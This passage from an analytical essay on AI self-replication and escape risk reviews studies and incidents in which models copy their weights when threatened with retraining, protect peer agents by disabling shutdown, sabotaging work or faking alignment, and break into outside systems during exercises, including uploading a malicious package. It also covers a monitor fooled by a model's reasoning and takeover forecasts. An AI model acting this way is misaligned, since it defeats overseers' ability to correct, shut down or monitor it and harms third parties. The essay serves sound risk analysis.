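Two studies from 2024 came closer to that step, in situations researchers had constructed. According to Air and colleagues, Meinke and colleagues told models they would be replaced, and some then tried to copy their weights to an outside server. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The low control rate suggests that the threat of retraining caused the behaviour and that the model had little general tendency to leave.

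*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues, found related behaviour in eight newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The tested model either evaluated another AI agent's work or managed the server storage that held that agent's weights, according to *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a later replication project. All eight models acted to protect themselves or the other agent without being asked, by deliberately introducing errors, disabling shutdown processes, pretending to be aligned or copying weights out.

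Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other agent, among the highest rates in the experiments. Dawn Song, whose team ran the experiments, told Fortune that their prompts contained no language stressing the importance of the goal. Critics often fault such tests for including that kind of language, which businesses almost never use.

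The instrumental argument doesn't easily explain these results, because saving another agent doesn't obviously help with the model's own task. Models may have learned from human writing to protect colleagues. If so, the objection is right that usefulness doesn't determine what a trained model does. But that isn't very reassuring, because training can also produce inclinations that nobody intended and that serve no assigned goal.

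A model that would never copy itself might still copy another model's weights. This isn't self-replication, but it could put those weights outside the developer's control, which the escape scenario requires.

Small changes to the situation again had large effects. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes an experiment in which four models faced decisions about a shutdown. When the scenario also included another AI agent, the rate at which GPT-4o protected itself rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 2% to 83%. Some models complied fully. Rates this sensitive are a poor guide to how often the models would resist in ordinary use, where situations vary much more.

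### How much the absence of attempts proves

The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by December 2025. This is good evidence that such attempts weren't common in the models it tested, but much weaker evidence about rare behaviour. If a model tried once in every 100,000 tasks on average, a tester who ran 10,000 tasks would have a 90% chance of seeing no attempts, but ten million tasks in everyday use would produce about 100.

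Anthropic has searched a far larger set of records, though for a different purpose. In July 2026, it disclosed three break-ins by Claude models, and in August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, for signs that a model had reached the internet, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

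A model would have needed a connection to copy itself to an outside server, so this search should have caught most such cases. The search isn't conclusive, because it relied on one Claude model to judge the behaviour of others, and Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident.

### What the break-ins suggest about motive

All four incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it available. Anthropic's assessment, published in September 2026, covers seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

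In the run that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 tried to find money to pay for a phone number it needed, and later uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Nobody had told it to look for money or get into other companies' systems. It did these things because they seemed to help with the exercise, much as the instrumental argument predicts. Anthropic doesn't report that the model tried to copy itself.

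Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and called the incidents closer to operational failures, but it has since withdrawn that judgement. When Anthropic's researchers restarted the model partway through the run and made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

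The other models responded better to evidence about what they were allowed to do. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but it kept attacking in most reruns, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

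Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide what the models had done, which is evidence against a hidden goal of spreading. But Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Its written reasoning also led one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems to classify the environment as simulated, so that monitor would have missed the attack even though Anthropic found no attempt to hide it.

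In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. That is a clear improvement, but before acting, the newer models always wrote, correctly, that the tests were simulations. Anthropic's pre-release tests had also failed to reveal misalignment this severe.

Agents from other companies have overstepped too, including those that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how they would be scored on their test. Separately, in July 2026, the AI Security Institute ran a security challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs (8%) an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Such overreach isn't especially rare when an agent has a hard task, hacking skills and an open internet connection.

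### Agents that released self-replicating malware

One experiment produced a different kind of unrequested replication. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a shared machine. They asked each copy to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. They ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

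The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and released increasingly aggressive self-replicating malware. Some disguised their programs as another agent's. Hiding helped with the task here, whereas Anthropic's September assessment found no concealment in the real break-ins.

The malware consisted of ordinary programs, and Anthropic doesn't describe any agent copying a model. The experiment still supports the idea that a model can release something that replicates without having its own survival as a goal. These agents were doing routine programming work and used self-replicating programs to stop rivals from undoing it.

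Newer models were better at ending the conflict. Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malware and asked a human to step in. But some Mythos runs reached a truce only after one agent had locked out the others. If an agent's software had already spread to outside machines, the agent might not be able to undo the damage when it changed course.

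### Why the reason for copying matters

An AI could copy itself because it values its own survival, because copies would help with a task, or because a person told it to, and each reason leads to a different threat.

An AI that valued its own continuation would have no natural stopping point. It would need its own weights, not a substitute model such as Qwen. It would also have a reason to behave well until it had a good chance of escaping, so tests might badly underestimate the danger. This motive has the least evidence, almost all of it from constructed situations. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it does not believe the model has dangerous coherent goals.

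That judgement is less reassuring about an AI that copies itself to get a task done, because an AI can be reckless without having such goals. It could start copying itself during ordinary work, whenever a task was too large or was blocked, so it would have many more occasions to do so. It wouldn't need to copy its own weights, because an open-weight model could be used instead. In principle the copying would end with the task, but copies on other machines might carry on because nobody had told them it was over. Clear limits in the instructions would help with some models, as they did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.7, but Sonnet 4 and Mythos 5 show that such limits aren't enough.

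If a person orders an AI to copy itself, the AI's own inclinations matter only if it refuses. Something similar is true of the later copies in a chain, however the chain started, because each copy can receive its instructions from the one before. In Palisade's experiment across four countries, every copy passed on the original prompt. An AI that began copying itself for its own reasons would therefore need successors that either shared its aims or followed its orders, and they might do neither. In Palisade's other chain, Qwen3.5-122B refused in most runs at the third stage.

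## When an AI could have this ability

Some AI models can already copy themselves between machines that researchers have prepared for them. Nobody has shown an AI whose copies survive for weeks on the open internet, and an AI that could outplan everyone trying to remove it exists only in forecasts. People who disagree about whether AI can already replicate itself may have different abilities in mind.

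### Copying, surviving and outplanning

It is fairly clear when AI models became able to copy themselves between prepared machines. On Palisade's test, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% between Anthropic's models of May 2025 and February 2026. Smaller models can do it too. The Toronto researchers who built the AI-driven worm say on CleverHans, a research blog, that they wanted to check whether small, free models are too weak to pose a serious threat, as many people in policy debates had assumed. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, puts the success rate of the worm's full attack at about 37%. Clark considers that high enough to be concerning but low enough to make the worm a useful test for future open-weight models.

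It is harder to predict when an AI could survive on the open internet, because that depends on defenders as well as on the AI. A model that could last for weeks on the servers of 2026 might not last on those of 2028. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman wrote that a full rogue replicator did not yet exist. The first one may not be especially intelligent. The Conficker worm had no intelligence and lasted for years on neglected computers, so a modestly capable AI that happened to suit such machines might survive before a much more capable one did.

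Any estimate of when an AI could outplan its opponents and defend a secure base has to come from forecasts of general AI progress, because no experiment gives a date.

### Agent-2 and the events of 2026

*AI 2027* puts Agent-2's ability to escape and replicate in January 2027. The table compares that passage's claims with the closest public evidence from before December 2026.

| What Agent-2 might be able to do | Closest public evidence |
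|---|---|
| Break into AI servers | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July |
| Install copies of itself | Open-weight models copied themselves onto easy targets in Palisade's tests |
| Avoid detection | Hugging Face probably noticed the agents within four days |
| Use a secure base for its own goals | None |

No single model has done all of this, but real AI systems can probably already hack as well as the fictional Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once. OpenAI's Astra can already break into many well-protected systems.

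Developers' defences may be weaker than in *AI 2027*, where the fictional company OpenBrain is secure against insiders and top criminal groups by mid-2026. In an August 2026 review, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that level of security because they were not secure against current AI agents. It added that the protection of model weights alone might be better.

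### How the authors have moved their dates

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do virtually any intellectual work). Their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds of arriving, were somewhat later, so the title suggests more certainty than they had. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

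The AI 2027 forecasters first moved their dates later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario.

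Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" then moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. By August, the group estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Counting from that story's publication in April 2025, Agent-2 would arrive between March and October 2027 instead of in January.

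The largest change came in November, after METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the story. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

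Outsiders can't properly check the evidence behind this revision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The speed-up also surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model, and they have not settled on an explanation for the error.

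Others interpret METR's findings similarly but don't always reach the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI can fully drive its own improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. He argues that a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that such a shortage could still slow progress later.

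Davidson's distinction matters for self-replication because an AI that could replace a company's research staff could presumably set up a model on an unfamiliar server, but might not be able to outwit everyone trying to remove it. Whether it could do so probably depends on how much further AI progresses.

These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. That is already partly false, since OpenAI paused some of its training after July.

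### A million rogue copies in early 2027

The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, an alternative version of the story, has AI systems escaping earlier and in much larger numbers. In early 2026, a company in this scenario develops the first AI able to replicate without human control. The first wave of rogue AIs follows about six months later, when someone releases a sufficiently capable open-weight model. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026, a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

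People start most of this growth, some by running the model carelessly and others by giving it money and telling it to spread. In November 2026, about 70% of the copies exist to earn income, much of which pays for more computing power. Another 20% work on cyberwarfare with state support, and only 3% have destructive goals.

The rise to a million depends on several further events in the scenario. China steals Agent-2, and the United States and China both deploy AI for cyberwarfare. Some copies of Agent-2 rent computing power, and someone at a cloud provider notices them, takes the weights and sells access. People persuade other copies to hand over their weights. Within about a month, anyone with enough computing power can run Agent-2, and it replaces most of the older rogue AIs.

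The scenario also assumes that governments can't remove the copies without shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much. In the scenario, governments target the most harmful copies first, and the total number of copies keeps rising.

The population grows slowly compared with the estimates from Palisade and Anthropic. If it reaches a million in March, it has doubled about every five weeks since November. With a doubling time of three days, it would have grown from 100,000 to a million in ten days. Growth in this story is therefore limited by the supply of money and computing power, and faster copying would make little difference.

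That supply may still be an overestimate. The figures in *AI 2027* imply that a million rogue copies of Agent-2 would need as much computing power as OpenBrain has, and that 1.7 million would need about a quarter of the world's total. The numbers are more plausible if many of the copies are smaller models or are idle most of the time, or if the world's stock of chips grows quickly in 2027.

The first of the scenario's dates has already passed. Capable open-weight models exist, and researchers have used them to build worms in laboratories, but there is no public evidence of anything like 100,000 rogue AIs in November 2026. This suggests that releasing a capable open-weight model isn't enough to start such a population within a few months, though it doesn't show that one is impossible.

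### Whether anyone would notice, and whether weak systems come first

Later in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, in October 2027, a far more capable model called Agent-4 learns that OpenBrain plans to replace it with a safer AI, and escapes. People notice the escape, having already lived with weaker rogue AIs for more than a year.

| Scenario | Do people notice the escape? | Do weaker AIs escape first? |
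|---|---|---|
| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | No | None described |
| *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* | Largely not | None described |
| *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* | Yes, at once | None described |
| *AI and Leviathan* | Yes | Yes |
| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | Yes | Yes |

The stories in which an AI escapes in secret are also among those that leave people the least time. In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, humanity is gone within a month of the AI's arrival. In *AI and Leviathan*, several weak agents leak onto the internet and behave like clever malware. Countries respond by taking control of computing and telecommunications, and shortages of data and computing power delay superintelligence. Rogue AIs are one of many problems in that world.

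These stories aren't evidence about what will happen. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* also drew on the other four, so any agreement with them isn't independent. But comparing the stories shows how much depends on hardware. If capable models need dozens of scarce chips, a large population of copies would be hard to hide, and a secret escape would have to involve few copies. If a capable model could run on ordinary computers, weaker models would probably have spread there first, unless one company moved far ahead of the rest.

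### What the trends measure

Zhou and Freeman make the most specific forecast about copying. They predict that small models will match GLM-5.2 on their simplified test by the end of 2026. Nobody was defending the machines in that test, so even if they are right, we would learn when small models can do another kind of copying between prepared machines, but very little about whether the copies would survive.

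The best-known general trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks and reaches up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year, so it would reach 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks, by November 2027.

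The horizon measures how much human work a task contains, and an AI may finish that work in far less time. A seven-week horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI could survive on the internet for seven weeks. A copy could also sit on a forgotten server for months while doing almost nothing. To survive, an AI has to deal with many small problems, some of them created by people who want to remove it.

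The measurement is also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that changing the tasks and testing software shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the rest would take. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

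Forecasts based on the trend have still done reasonably well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by March, and Cotra called the prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's latest figure is 27 hours, so the prediction now looks about right, although METR has since added harder tasks.

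### Why prepared tests may mislead

A time horizon that doubles every few months shows that AI is improving on fixed tests, but not that it is gaining on defenders, who also change what they do. They repair flaws, study the copies they find and use AI themselves, as Hugging Face did in July.

Real work is also messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the trends implied that AI could complete tasks 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If AI improved as fast at real work as it does on METR's tests, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that AI is improving more slowly at real work, which would make the delay longer.

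In some parts of self-replication, an AI can tell immediately whether it has succeeded, such as when it tries to break into a machine or checks whether a new copy responds. Companies can train models on these tasks by rewarding success. An AI trying to stay hidden gets much worse feedback. It may not learn that someone has noticed it until its copies start to disappear, and by then it may be unable to tell which mistake gave it away.

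METR's results show a similar difference, with models doing worse on tasks that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is therefore reasonable to expect AI to become good at breaking in and copying before it becomes good at staying hidden for weeks.

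Public trends can also make AI look weaker than it is. METR's November figures cover public models, while companies test stronger ones internally for some time before release. If a company's internal model were six months ahead and the trend held, its time horizon would be about three times as long as the public models'. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does not release Agent-2 at this stage, and only a small group knows what it can do. A real company could likewise have a model with these abilities for months before anyone outside found out.

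### What weaker escapes would change

If weak systems escaped first, they might lead people to prepare for stronger ones. OpenAI paused training and tightened its monitoring in response to the July break-in at Hugging Face, even though no model weights escaped. An AI that spread from server to server would probably prompt a larger response, from governments as well as companies. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, constant trouble from rogue AIs gives the United States and China a lasting reason to cooperate.

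Clumsy escapes could improve defences even if politicians ignored them. They would reveal which servers were exposed and give cloud companies a reason to check who was renting their chips. Import AI suggests that people may need to release AI agents to fight hostile ones. These agents would also be risky, because software that enters other people's machines to clean them is hard to control and could be mistaken for an attack.

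The history of worms suggests that warnings work only partly. After Code Red's first outbreak, only about a third of the owners of infected computers had installed the patch by the time the worm spread again. If the first few AI replicators are slow and easy to remove, companies could also conclude that the danger was exaggerated, or build defences that stop only weak systems. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, cloud providers introduce strict identity checks, but Agent-2 gets past most of them because they were designed with less capable AI in mind.

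The earliest warning might come from the agents described in *Personality self-replicators*, which copy only their text files. That warning would be relatively safe, because the company whose model they use could cut off their access.

A warning from open-weight models would come later and leave less time. The AI Futures Project cites an analysis that puts Chinese models, which include many of the best open-weight ones, about seven months behind the leaders. On METR's trend, models seven months ahead can do tasks almost four times as long. By the time an open-weight model first spread by itself, the leading companies could already have much more capable models, and their unreleased ones could be even further ahead.
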